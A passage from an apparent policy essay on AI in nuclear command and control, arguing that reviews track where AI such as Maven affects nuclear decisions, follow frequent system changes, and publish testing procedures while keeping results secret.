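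The 1993 papers show that the last of these was doubtful long before AI, and the failures at Cheyenne Mountain should have weakened the first. AI makes both problems worse. Williams's most persuasive point is that governments should find out where AI already affects nuclear decisions, including through intelligence analysis and targeting. A review limited to certified nuclear equipment would miss a system like Maven.

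Such a review would soon be out of date. At 125 changes a year, the system would accumulate 625 changes between reviews held every five years. The reviewers should therefore examine how the owners report and test changes, as well as the system as it stands.

The results of testing an AI layer will probably stay secret, like the figures from NC3 tests, because an enemy could use a list of failures. It would be less risky to publish how the government tests the layer, who reviews it and which changes trigger a retest. The Air Force already publishes that much about the software that arms a bomb.
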